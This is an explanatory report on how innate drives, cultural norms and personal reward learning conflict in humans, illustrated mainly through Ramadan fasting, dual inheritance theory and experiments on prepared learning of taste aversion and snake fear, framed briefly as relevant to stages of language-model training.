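# When innate drives, cultural norms and personal experience conflict in humans, and whether the outcomes predict AI training

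## Three influences on behavior and how they can disagree

Psychologists, anthropologists and biologists study three influences on human behavior. Innate dispositions are the likes, fears and appetites people are born with. Cultural norms are the rules they pick up from parents, neighbors and friends. Individual reward learning is how they find out for themselves what works and what hurts. Most of the time the three agree, as when a hungry person sits down at the usual hour to a dish that tasted good last week. It is then hard to tell which influence mattered. When they conflict, as when a monk gives up sex or a diner learns to enjoy a pepper that burns the mouth, one can at least ask which influence prevailed over which.

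The same question comes up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers also shape them in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then adjusts it using example answers, people's preferences and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A later stage can conflict with what an earlier one taught, so this report also asks whether the human cases help predict which stage will prevail.

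### What the three influences are

An innate disposition is a tendency, developed without teaching, to feel, want, avoid or learn something. For example, *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes how newborns make a pleased, almost laughing face when given sugar and grimace when given something bitter or sour. The usual explanation is that sweet foods are rich in energy and most poisonous compounds taste bitter. Innate dispositions that push a person toward or away from something, such as hunger, fear and sexual desire, are called drives.

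"Innate" describes a tendency that first appears without teaching. The environment still plays a part, since every trait develops through genes and surroundings together; even an eye needs light to develop properly. Innate tendencies can also change; infants can come to like certain bitter foods after repeated exposure, according to *Developmental Perspectives on Nutrition and Obesity From Gestation to Adolescence*.

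A cultural norm is a shared rule of conduct that people learn from others and enforce with approval or punishment. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of how close to stand to someone while talking. Few people could state the rule, but most notice when somebody breaks it. The punishment may be only a step backward or some gossip, but breaking other norms can lead to ostracism or violence. Norms also vary between groups in ways that the landscape does not explain. Some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and in communal rituals. People acquire norms through social learning, which means learning from what others do, say or teach. They also learn things that are not norms this way, such as how to tie a knot.

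Individual reward learning means changing one's behavior in response to the good and bad results of one's own actions. A commuter tries a side street, gets home ten minutes sooner and takes it again the next day. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) splits the process into two steps. A person first learns that a sight or sound goes with a reward (this fruit tastes sweet), then learns which action obtains it (climbing the tree, or paying the grocer).

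Much of this learning seems to run on surprise. Midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond to the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, and Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, connects that signal to the standard learning rule:

error = reward received − reward predicted

new prediction = old prediction + (learning rate × error)

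Suppose someone expects a café's coffee to be worth 4 and it turns out to be worth 8. The error is 4, so with a learning rate of one half, the prediction rises to 6. The same coffee tomorrow produces an error of only 2, and only a better coffee would be as surprising as the first. An action repeated often enough can also become a habit, which Rolls treats separately. A habit continues even after the reward has lost its value, for instance when an animal is already full.

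All three influences affect how a child responds to a plate of bitter greens. The innate response is to refuse them, the family norm is to eat what is served, and the child's past experience with greens also matters. These influences interact. *Early Taste Experiences and Later Food Choices* reports that forcing a child to eat a food lowers the child's liking for it, while restricting a food raises it. Parents who enforce the norm can therefore get the child to eat the greens but make the child like them less.

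### How they depend on one another

The three influences cannot be weighed against each other as separate forces. Reward learning requires that some things already feel good or bad, because otherwise there would be no result to learn from. Rolls estimates that there are around a hundred of these unlearned rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes, including sweet taste, pain and pleasant touch. He allows that some of them may turn out to be learned. Other things acquire value by association. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* gives the examples of money, which becomes rewarding because it buys food, and a thumbs-up on Facebook, which becomes rewarding because it signals appreciation.

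According to Rolls, genes mostly specify what is rewarding, and the animal has to discover how to get it. Even the appetite for a missing vitamin appears to work this way. A deficient animal eats food containing the vitamin, feels better some time later, links the improvement to the taste, and only then starts choosing that food.

Norms draw on the same rewards. Rolls lists group acceptance and approval as probably unlearned rewards, and if he is right, a frown works on a child partly because children don't have to learn to mind it. What people learn socially can also change what they enjoy. In one of his group's experiments, participants smelled the same cheesy odor under two labels, "Cheddar cheese" and "Body odor". They rated it more pleasant as cheese, and activity in brain regions that represent reward value changed with the ratings, so the label probably affected their enjoyment and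 not just what they reported. A label is much simpler than a norm, but the experiment shows that learned meaning can change a fairly basic pleasure.

Humans also have a capacity to learn norms. Preschoolers pick up norms quickly, often without explicit instruction, and soon start correcting other people. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2007 that this capacity depends on two innate mechanisms. One detects signs of a norm and infers its content. The other stores the norm, recognizes when it applies, and produces the motivation to comply and to punish those who don't. This would explain why every known society has norms but their content differs so much. The psychologist Celia Heyes thinks less of this capacity is innate. In her view, children begin with general-purpose learning and later acquire from their culture a specialized skill for thinking about rules,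 much as they learn to read. Both accounts require some inborn ability to learn. Many researchers also propose inborn tendencies that affect whom people learn from, chiefly tendencies to copy the majority and to copy people of high standing.

Even social learning and individual learning overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that a person experimenting alone is still surrounded by buildings, tools and domesticated plants that earlier people shaped. "Personal experience" here therefore means the results of a person's own actions, whether or not other people shaped the setting.

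### Following a norm for its own sake

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but stays under the 55 mph limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she reaches a stretch that she knows has no police, she speeds up. The norm influences her only through incentives. By contrast, a person follows an internalized norm for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. *How we learn social norms* adds that the person keeps to it even when the people nearby do not.

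People who have internalized a norm sometimes break it. Someone can feel obliged to leave a 20% tip and still leave nothing. So one lapse is poor evidence that a person hasn't internalized a norm, and following it in front of witnesses doesn't show much either. Better evidence is whether the behavior and the feeling of obligation persist once the sanctions are gone.

The source of an internalized norm's motivating force is an open question, and the answer affects how one describes a conflict. Kelly sets out several possibilities without committing to one. The norm may draw on emotions such as anger or disgust, or on other existing sources of motivation such as the urge to imitate, or the mind may have a kind of motivation specific to norms. If a food taboo works through disgust, a hungry person's refusal of the food is not purely a conflict between culture and nature, because hunger and disgust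 are both innate and culture has supplied the target of the disgust.

Simulations offer a plausible account of how humans could have evolved the capacity to internalize norms. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated groups whose members chose whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who shirked. At first, norms had no effect on these choices. Internalization then evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily where groups promoted punishment of shirkers than where they promoted participation alone. Most individuals typically ended up internalizing norms to an intermediate degree, but some runs also produced a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of the harm to themselves and a few whom norms did not affect at all. A simulation can only show that such variation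 is possible, but that possibility is a reason not to assume that a norm is equally strong in everybody.

### Defying a drive and defying genetic fitness

The conflicts so far have been between things that people feel or want. These are easy to confuse with conflicts between what people want and their genetic fitness, which is the number of copies of a person's genes passed on through their own children and those of relatives. For example, a worker bee's barbed sting tears her body apart, but genes for it can spread because the queen it protects carries copies of them.

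People don't need to want reproductive fitness, and hardly anyone does. As the psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Against Nature*, "people don't selfishly spread their genes; genes selfishly spread themselves." The genes that lasted were the ones that built brains that enjoy sex, health, friends and children, because those enjoyments tended to lead to descendants in the environments where humans evolved. The genes' "goal" is a metaphor for this process, and it differs from the real goals that people have.

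Acting against an innate drive is different from reducing one's fitness, and contraception shows the difference most clearly. A couple who use it can satisfy their sexual desire while having fewer children than they otherwise would, which lowers their fitness. A patient who swallows bitter medicine acts against an innate aversion, but by surviving may well leave more descendants. Keeping a lifelong vow of celibacy goes against the sexual drive and will usually reduce fitness too. "Culture beat biology" could describe any of these cases, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer names the drive or the effect on fitness.

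Deliberate reasoning can create the same gap. Rolls gives the example of someone who decides not to have children so they can devote themselves to science or music. He suggests that the ability to plan evolved because planning was at least sometimes good for the planner's genes, and that such decisions are an unforeseen consequence. Some biologists have looked for a hidden genetic benefit in such behavior, such as childless people helping to raise their nieces and nephews. Pinker finds these explanations strained.

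### Genes and culture as two inheritances

Dual inheritance theory offers one explanation of how behavior that lowers fitness can become common and stay common. People inherit genes from their parents, but they inherit skills, beliefs and norms from anyone they learn from. Because the routes differ, something that spreads well by one can do harm by the other. Feldman and Laland (1996) date the mathematical study of the subject to 1973, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a simple model of cultural transmission. They also give an example of a farming custom affecting genetic evolution. West African farmers who cleared forest to grow yams left pools of standing water where mosquitoes bred, and this strengthened natural selection for the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria.

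The basic argument about conflict is short. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, define fitness broadly, as how effectively a trait propagates itself. A behavior that depends on both genes and culture then has two fitnesses. Write *g* for a person's genes and *c* for their culture, with *W*<sub>G</sub>(*g*, *c*) for genetic fitness and *W*<sub>C</sub>(*g*, *c*) for cultural fitness. Selection on genes changes *g* in whatever direction raises *W*<sub>G</sub>, taking the culture as it stands. Selection on culture changes *c* in whatever direction raises *W*<sub>C</sub>, taking the genes as they stand. Things settle only where neither change brings any further gain:

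∂*W*<sub>G</sub>/∂*g* = 0 and ∂*W*<sub>C</sub>/∂*c* = 0

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. It is generally not the best point for either the genes or the culture.

The same trouble doesn't arise between two chromosomes in one body, because both reach children by the same rules. A single *W* therefore serves for both, and the two conditions are those for its maximum. Culture is passed on differently. Parents hand over genes once, at conception, and in equal shares, while teaching goes on for years and one parent may do most of it. Early lessons also affect which later ones a child accepts. Most importantly, culture can pass between people who aren't related. A teacher who devotes to pupils the resources that might have gone to children of their own can have many cultural offspring and no genetic ones. Boyd and Richerson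 suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

Boyd and Richerson compare their models to parables. In the models, particular cultural traits can lower genetic fitness, but the capacity for culture must raise it overall, or selection would remove that capacity. They later developed the theory at book length in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

Boyd and Richerson's later essay *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* explains why selection has not produced people who copy only what is good for them. Their example is a young Aleut learning to build a kayak. He can try one or two changes to the design his father and cousins use, but he can't test every choice of frame, skin and joint, so he does best to copy nearly all of it. Trusting his relatives also exposes him to any useless or dangerous beliefs they hold, and he can't remove that risk without also losing what they know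 about building kayaks.

Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists explain self-defeating behavior differently. They think that minds adapted to small foraging bands go wrong around novelties such as syringes, sugar bowls and reliable contraceptives. Colleran (2016) calls this the mismatch approach in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Both explanations can be right, about different behaviors, but they make different predictions. If mismatch were the only cause, self-defeating behavior should be concentrated where the surroundings are new. Harmful customs should also turn up in small, old societies whose surroundings have hardly changed if the drawbacks of copying matter as much as Boyd and Richerson think.

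## How to judge which influence won

Before testing predictions like these, one has to establish that a custom prevailed over an innate disposition. People often assume this too quickly, and following seven steps in order catches most of the mistakes. Fasting in Ramadan, the ninth month of the Islamic calendar, is a good example because nearly everyone gets hungry, the religious rule is explicit, and researchers have studied the practice from many sides.

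### Step 1: Name the act

Muslims who keep the Ramadan fast go without food, drink, tobacco and sex from dawn to sunset for 29 or 30 days. Each day's fast usually lasts 10 to 19 hours, depending on place and season, according to *Nutritional, sleep, physical activity, and quality-of-life changes during Ramadan fasting*. At night they may eat as much as they like, and they usually have one meal after sunset and another before dawn.

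So the act is going without food in the daytime, not eating less overall. *The dietary changes during Ramadan and their impact on anthropometry, blood pressure* (Al-Jafar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on food diaries that 56 people in London kept for three days before Ramadan and three days during it. They recorded about 1,530 kilocalories a day before and 1,500 during, which is no real change, though they ate 62% more sugar during Ramadan. Studies elsewhere disagree about total intake, but pooling them gives a reduction of only about 140 kilocalories a day.

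Ramadan fasting moves meals to the night for a month, but total food eaten, which measures the behavior directly, hardly changes. Someone who doesn't check this total may wrongly claim that religion overrides hunger for the month.

### Step 2: Show each push separately

To show that two influences conflict, we should be able to observe each one in people who don't feel the other. With the Ramadan fast, hunger is the easier one to observe, because non-Muslims eat during the day, and so do Muslims in the other eleven months.

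It is harder to find people who accept the rule but never get hungry. Religious duties that don't involve hunger are a reasonable substitute. In a survey of more than 38,000 Muslims, which Pew Research Center's *Most Muslims say they fast during Ramadan* summarizes, the median across 39 countries and territories was 63% for praying five times a day and 93% for fasting. Religion evidently moves people when there is no hunger to resist. (Fasting may be the more common of the two because it lasts only a month.)

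Exemptions also help, because people exempt from the Ramadan fast, including children, travelers, the sick and menstruating women, still get hungry. Fleischmann, Sindiani and Korman (2026), in *When hunger and thirst part ways*, followed 287 Muslims in Israel through Ramadan. In the fourth week, ten of the 167 women and none of the 120 men reported breaking the fast in the past week. Nine of the ten gave menstruation or health as the reason. Since most of those who broke the fast were allowed to, the rule probably stopped the others.

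Without first checking that a drive was present, researchers can wrongly conclude that a norm overrode it. A man who never wants breakfast isn't resisting hunger when he fasts until noon. Researchers can spot this error by looking at people who have never heard of the rule, since they will behave the same way.

### Step 3: Choose the outcome

One influence overrides another when the two push toward different outcomes and the first determines what happens. Outcomes can be judged at the level of the act, the feeling, or the effect on health or genetic fitness, and different influences can win at different levels in the same case.

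During Ramadan, what people do clearly differs from what they feel. Finch (1998), in *Appetite Changes Under Free-Living Conditions During Ramadan Fasting*, had 41 Muslims in Reading, England, rate their hunger every hour. They kept the fast even though their hunger rose substantially over each day.

But the feeling can change. Fleischmann and colleagues asked people how hungry they had been at the hungriest point of the day. The share who said moderately or very hungry fell from 61% before Ramadan to 47% after a week of fasting and 42% in the fourth week. The corresponding figures for thirst rose from 48% to 58%, then fell to 54%. Non-fasting Arabic speakers from Christian, Druze and other communities showed no comparable changes over the same weeks.

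Some of the decline in hunger may come from individual learning. The women in Reading were hungrier than the men early in the month but about equally hungry by the end. They had spent many afternoons cooking food they couldn't eat until sunset, and Finch suggests that the sight and smell of food came to trigger less hunger because no meal followed. If so, the norm reduced hunger indirectly, by changing what people experienced.

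People who skip this step tend to argue past each other. One cites the near-universal fasting as evidence that culture won, and another cites the hunger as evidence that biology won. Both have their facts right, but they go wrong when they use evidence about one outcome to draw a conclusion about another.

### Step 4: Find a comparison group and, if possible, a dose effect

A change during Ramadan may come from something other than fasting, such as the season. A comparison group that lives through the same weeks without fasting helps to rule this out. A comparison group also provides the base rate, meaning how often something would happen anyway. Researchers dispute the base rate for marriages between people who grew up together on a kibbutz.

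A dose effect is a larger result from a larger amount of the supposed cause. Ramadan provides a natural example because the length of the daily fast varies with season and latitude. The Islamic year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons in about 33 years. The daily fast is longer in Bangladesh than in Turkey when Ramadan falls in the northern winter, and longer in Turkey when it falls in the northern summer.

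*Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2015) used these differences to study whole countries. Longer fasts reduced economic growth in Muslim countries. When the difference in the daily fast between Bangladesh and Turkey was at its largest, 1.4 hours, the paper's estimates implied a growth gap of about one percentage point. Yet longer fasts also led Muslims to report more happiness and satisfaction with life. Neither effect appeared among non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries, so long summer days alone probably don't explain them.

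As *Fasting and Well Being* points out, the comparison is between years with longer and shorter fasts, not between fasting weeks and ordinary weeks, so it doesn't show that fasting feels pleasant.

Using hours as the dose is also a problem because a longer fast increases more than hunger. *Commitment through Sacrifice* reports that longer fasts strengthen people's religiosity. Daily Sabah describes a study in which Muslim judges acquitted about 40% more often during Ramadan and became more lenient with each extra hour of fasting, contrary to the well-known idea that hungry judges are harsher. Non-Muslim judges didn't change. Hunger and religiosity apparently both grow with the length of the fast, so a dose effect can show that the fast matters without showing which part of it does.

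### Step 5: Ask who decides and who bears the cost

When healthy adults fast, only they go hungry, but fasting during pregnancy may also harm the child. Pregnant women may postpone the fast, but some feel guilty about asking to, and they are expected to make up the days later, perhaps as the only person in the household fasting. Many fast anyway. *The impact of healthcare provision on immigrant pregnancy behaviors* reports fasting rates during pregnancy of about 40% in Germany, 43% in the UK, 54% in the Netherlands, 88% in Pakistan and 99% in Bangladesh.

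Almond and Mazumder (2011), in *Health Capital and the Prenatal Environment*, used Michigan records of about 50,000 births to mothers of Arab ancestry to look for effects of Ramadan fasting on the children. Babies whose time in the womb overlapped with Ramadan were 18 grams lighter on average. The estimate rose to about 40 grams, or 1.2% of the average birth weight, when the fast fell in the first two months of pregnancy and on the longest days of the year. Babies of non-Arab mothers showed no difference.

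They also found that Muslim adults in Uganda, and adults in Iraq, were about 20% more likely to report a disability if Ramadan had fallen early in their mothers' pregnancies. About 5% of adults in Uganda report one, so this would be roughly one extra person in a hundred. In *In Utero Ramadan Exposure and Children's Academic Performance*, Almond, Mazumder and Van Ewijk found that seven-year-olds from Pakistani and Bangladeshi families in England scored slightly lower on tests, by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, if they had been exposed to Ramadan in the womb.

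If these effects are real, it would be misleading to describe them as harm that fasters willingly accept, since the children had no choice. The same problem is much more serious for customs in which parents decide for their daughters. Checking whether people who didn't perform the act were harmed can reveal this mistake.

### Step 6: Rule out coercion and self-selection

Some Muslim-majority countries punish people for eating in public during Ramadan, so high rates of fasting there could partly reflect fear of the police. (Coercion raises similar doubts about pilots who "volunteered" for suicide missions.) Legal coercion can't explain fasting in the United States, which has no such law. Pew Research Center found in 2017 that eight in ten American Muslims said they fasted, about twice the share who prayed five times a day. Family pressure might explain some of this, but norms usually work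 through approval and disapproval, so such pressure leaves open how far people have internalized the norm without ruling out its influence.

The other danger is self-selection, where people sort themselves into the groups a researcher compares. Fleischmann and colleagues recruited only people who fasted regularly and planned to do so again, so the very low rate of broken fasts in their study is weak evidence about Muslims in general. Sorting can also happen during a study. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found that when fasts got longer, the people likely to be less committed went to the mosque less and the more committed went more. A researcher who surveyed only people at mosques would wrongly conclude that hardship makes everyone more devout.

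Self-selection probably also explains much of the disagreement about birth weight. Most studies compare pregnant women who fasted with those who didn't. *Ramadan Fasting during Pregnancy and Health Outcomes in Offspring*, a review, counts thirteen such studies of medium or high quality that found no significant difference, and one high-quality study in which the fasting mothers' babies were 108 grams lighter. In another study, the fasting mothers' babies were 100 grams heavier, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in the mothers' body mass index, education and age. If healthier women are more willing to fast, a simple comparison can hide harm caused by fasting.

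Almond and Mazumder avoided this by comparing pregnancies that overlapped with Ramadan with pregnancies that didn't, regardless of whether the mother fasted. Because Ramadan moves through the calendar, the overlap is close to chance, and they checked that it was unrelated to the parents' age, education and several other traits. Their averages include mothers who ate normally, and some who weren't Muslim, so they probably understate the effect of fasting. They also can't separate that effect from the effect of losing sleep during Ramadan.

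An average difference of 18 grams is also easy to miss in a small study, because newborns' weights differ by hundreds of grams. The null results are therefore compatible with the Michigan result, and a small average reduction in birth weight seems more likely than none. *Ramadan during pregnancy and the role of dietary intake for neonatal health* adds weak support from Nigeria. It reports that fasting mothers' babies were about 90 grams lighter, but the plausible range runs from 6 to 174 grams, and the mothers who fasted may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

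The evidence on other outcomes is mixed. *Chrononutrition during Pregnancy and Its Association with Maternal and Offspring Outcomes* pooled seven studies of premature birth and found no clear difference, though its uncertainty range included both moderate harm and moderate benefit. *No evidence for an association between in utero Ramadan exposure*, a study in Malaysia, found no link between this exposure and blood pressure or blood sugar in adulthood. The disability findings are more worrying but less certain, because census data can't show what happened in any particular pregnancy.

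### Step 7: See what happens when enforcement stops

Without this step, it is easy to mistake obedience for an internalized norm. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit only where there are police may seem to have internalized it.

The best evidence would be what people eat when they are alone, but surveys can't provide it because someone who snacks in secret may well tell an interviewer that they fast. The next best evidence comes from places where enforcement is weak. France doesn't enforce the fast. The share of Muslims there who said they fasted all month rose from 60% in 1989 to 73% in 2025, according to Ifop's *État des lieux du rapport à l'islam et à l'islamisme des musulmans* (2025), a poll that critics have disputed. Along with the American figure, this suggests that many people have internalized the norm.

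The pattern looks different for fasting in pregnancy, where the British rate of 43% is about half the Pakistani rate, although many British Muslims have family roots in Pakistan. Differences in medical advice, or between migrants and people who stay, could explain the gap, but fasting in pregnancy may depend more on the surrounding community than fasting in general does.

The norm can also fade for reasons unrelated to hunger. The low rates in Pew Research Center's survey include 44% in Albania, 43% in Azerbaijan and 30% in Kazakhstan, which all spent decades under communist governments that suppressed religion. People there are presumably no hungrier than people elsewhere, so it's more likely that fewer parents passed the practice on.

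Finally, the fasting rule no longer applies when Ramadan ends. The Israeli fasters' appetite peaked later in the day during the month but had returned to its normal timing a week afterward, so a month of fasting had not given them a lasting preference for eating at night.

### The verdict on Ramadan, by outcome

If we judge by what people do, the norm of fasting during Ramadan overrides hunger from dawn to sunset among most Muslims in most of the countries surveyed. It does so only during those hours, and at night people eat most of the food they missed.

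For the feeling, it doesn't. Hunger still builds up each day, even if it becomes milder over the month, and thirst gets worse.

The effect on health depends on who is fasting. After Ramadan, adults in the London project weighed 1.6 kilograms less on average and their systolic blood pressure was about 7 points lower, so fasting may not conflict with health in healthy adults. But these are before-and-after figures and need the comparison group from step 4. Fasting during pregnancy probably lowers the child's birth weight slightly and may cause more serious harm later.

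The effect on genetic fitness is the least certain. Almond and Mazumder estimated that births to Arab mothers fell by 13% when the longest fasts came in the first month of pregnancy, with nearly all of the drop among boys. That would be a real loss of fitness, but the effect is surprisingly large for a month of daytime fasting and needs confirmation before anyone concludes that the norm overrides fitness too.

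## Checking that a disposition is innate: fears, tastes and what is easily learned

Hunger is clearly innate. It is harder to tell whether fear of snakes and disgust at certain foods are, because most adults grew up with stories about snakes and rules about food. If a person's fear of snakes came entirely from a grandmother's warnings, getting over it means replacing one learned response with another rather than overriding an innate disposition.

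It's also possible that people are born without a fear of snakes but with a readiness to acquire one. Psychologists call this prepared learning, an innate tendency to learn some associations faster, or lose them more slowly, than others. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to give animals or people the same experience with two different things, find that they learn more about one than the other, and rule out earlier experience as the cause of the difference.

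### Taste with illness, light with shock

The psychologist John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation when he noticed that his rats were drinking less, but only in the radiation chamber. The bottles there were plastic, while those in the home cages were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had come to associate with feeling ill.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes an experiment that Garcia and Koelling published in 1966. Rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a foot shock. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats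 did the reverse.

The reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If tastes were easier to notice than lights, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers objecting that it used too many treatments and others that it used too few. He and his colleagues got the same result with food pellets, where illness made rats avoid a taste and shock made them avoid a pellet size.

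The original study lacked control groups, which was a real weakness. Illness might temporarily make a rat wary of any new taste, and shock might make it wary of any light or noise, even if the rat hadn't linked the two. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both kinds of wariness exist but don't last long. To rule them out, they gave every rat in the main groups both a shock and an illness on different days, with only one of the two following the cue, and waited several days before the test. Rats still avoided a taste that had come before illness and a light that had come before shock, but showed no sign of having linked taste with shock or light with illness.

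Adult rats might have learned from a lifetime of meals that tastes predict stomach trouble. Domjan therefore repeated the experiment with rats one day old. Their eyes and ears hadn't opened, so he used the feel of cardboard in place of light and noise, and he found the same pattern. Adult rats can also link a taste to an illness that starts hours later, but the day-old pups learned only when the injection came immediately after the taste. Rats are apparently born ready to connect taste with illness, and the ability to connect them across a long delay develops later.

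In these experiments, the rats learned from their own bad experiences, but their innate readiness affected what they learned, so individual learning and innate disposition weren't competing.

### Instinct against reward training

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes innate behavior competing with training. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, trained animals commercially by rewarding them with food. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. The pigs worked fast at first, but over weeks or months they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier made this worse. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't earn enough food in a day.

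A raccoon trained to put coins in a metal box could manage one coin, though it was somewhat reluctant to let go. Given two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as a raccoon handles a crayfish. Some chickens trained to peck plastic capsules down a slide instead dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor, as if breaking open seed pods. The Brelands called this instinctive drift because the trained behavior drifted toward the way each species naturally handles food.

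Judging by the animals' behavior, an innate disposition overrode both reward training and hunger, which is also innate. But the Brelands were reporting problems from their business, without control groups, and had successfully trained more than 6,000 animals. Only about 20% of the chickens failed at the capsule task. So drift can happen in reward training, but we can't tell from the report how often it does.

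Instinctive drift may also be less purely instinctive than its name suggests. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that the food-handling behavior began in response to things that had meant nothing to the animal before training. On this account, the pig learned that coins come before food, and then started treating coins as food. This also fits the Brelands' chickens, which earned food by pulling a loop that batted a small ball across a toy field, while a cage kept them away from the ball. When the trainers removed the cage, the chickens chased the ball and pecked it, although pecking it had never earned them food. Rooting and pecking are innate in these animals, but they had to learn to direct them at the coins and the ball.

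### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes

Humans get many of their fears from other people, so it's useful to know whether a readiness to learn also affects what animals pick up by watching. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake. Such monkeys usually aren't afraid of snakes at first.

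The experimenters filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the film into two versions with identical frightened behavior, so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting to a smaller toy snake in one and to artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after, the experimenters put a toy snake or some flowers in front of each monkey, with a treat just behind, and timed how long the monkey took to reach past the object for the treat.

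Monkeys that had watched the snake film became much slower to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing and retreating to the back of the cage. Those that had watched the flower film still reached over the flowers quickly. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films in which another monkey reacted fearfully to either a toy crocodile or a toy rabbit and calmly to the other. Those that saw the fearful reaction to the crocodile learned to fear it. Those that saw the same reaction to the rabbit didn't learn to fear either toy, even though the crocodile was in their film too. In earlier work, monkeys had learned about as quickly from flowers as from snakes when either one signaled a reward, so inattention to flowers doesn't explain why the monkeys didn't learn to fear them.

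This is good evidence for prepared learning, because the monkeys had no earlier experience with any of these things. It's weaker evidence about why the readiness evolved. Cook and Mineka acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles prey on rhesus monkeys, and suggest testing primates that evolved in places without dangerous snakes. They also couldn't say which features of a snake a monkey responds to. The toys didn't slither or smell, so the monkeys must have responded to something else.

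Monkeys that are ready to learn a fear don't always learn it. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another of Mineka and Cook's experiments, in which monkeys watched a calm monkey with a snake before they watched a frightened one. Seeing the calm monkey first led them to learn less fear or none. The first example had a large effect, even on a fear that monkeys learn easily.

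### Whether people are the same

Similar experiments on people are harder to interpret. The experimenter shows participants a series of pictures and gives them a mild shock after some of the pictures. Participants start to sweat slightly when those pictures appear, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The experimenter then stops the shocks and measures how long this response takes to fade, a process called extinction. If people are prepared to fear snakes and spiders, the response should fade more slowly for pictures of those animals than for pictures of harmless things such as flowers.

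In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 of these experiments, with 1,887 participants. Only 10 found that fear of snakes and spiders faded more slowly. They concluded that prepared learning does not explain where phobias come from.

Tallying results like this is called vote counting. Each experiment counts as a yes if its result is statistically significant and a no if it isn't. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that this ignores statistical power, the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real. A small study of a small effect has low power, so it will usually count as a no even though the effect is real.

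Del Giudice first corrected the count. Six of the 32 experiments shared one pooled test, which left 27 tests. One study didn't include the relevant test, and another belonged among the positive results, leaving 11 positive results out of 26 tests. He then estimated that the type of picture accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in people's responses. Without the studies from the group of Arne Öhman, who had reported most of the early successes, the estimate fell to 1.2%. The early findings were probably exaggerated, perhaps because successful experiments were more likely to be published.

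A typical study in the set had 54 participants. If the true effect is 0.012, its power would be somewhere between 27% and 54%, depending on how closely each person's responses to the shocked and unshocked pictures are correlated. Getting the usual target of 80% would take between 100 and 230 people. We can use these figures to work out how many yes votes to expect:

expected significant results = number of tests × power

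On that basis, we would expect between 7 and 14 of the 26 tests to be significant, and 11 were. If there were no effect, about 5% would be significant by chance, which is only one or two of the 26. So if the effect is real but small, we should expect most of the tests not to be significant.

Researchers might have run many more tests and published mainly the successes. To get 11 significant results by luck alone, they would have needed about 220 tests, which seems unlikely, but they could also have tried several analyses and reported the best one. Del Giudice checked for selective reporting by looking at the p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. When there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Nine of these 11 were below 0.025, several of them far below, which is hard to get by selective reporting alone.

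I expect a large study to find a small effect, but nobody should be confident until someone runs one. Del Giudice himself calls the evidence far from conclusive and thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

Prepared fears are also supposed to resist reasoning. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, argue that humans have an evolved fear system that conscious thought can barely influence. If so, telling people that the shocks are over should do little to reduce their response to snakes. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *“Prepared” Fear or Socio‐Cultural Learning*, tested this with pictures of snakes, spiders and pointed guns, which are too recent for people to have evolved a fear of them. One experiment gave inconclusive evidence that the fear of snakes and spiders survived the announcement. When the researchers compared all three directly, the announcement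 reduced the response to each, with no difference between the animals and the guns.

Luck and colleagues take this as support for a cultural explanation, in which people learn that snakes are dangerous in the same way they learn it about guns. Their results count against the idea that prepared fears can't be changed by words, but less strongly against the idea that these fears fade more slowly when nobody says anything. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (Ney, Luck and colleagues, 2022) found that the response to angry faces faded more slowly than the response to neutral ones. A mild shock in a laboratory also doesn't produce anything like a phobia, so a sentence that removes a fear learned there might have no effect on a phobia.

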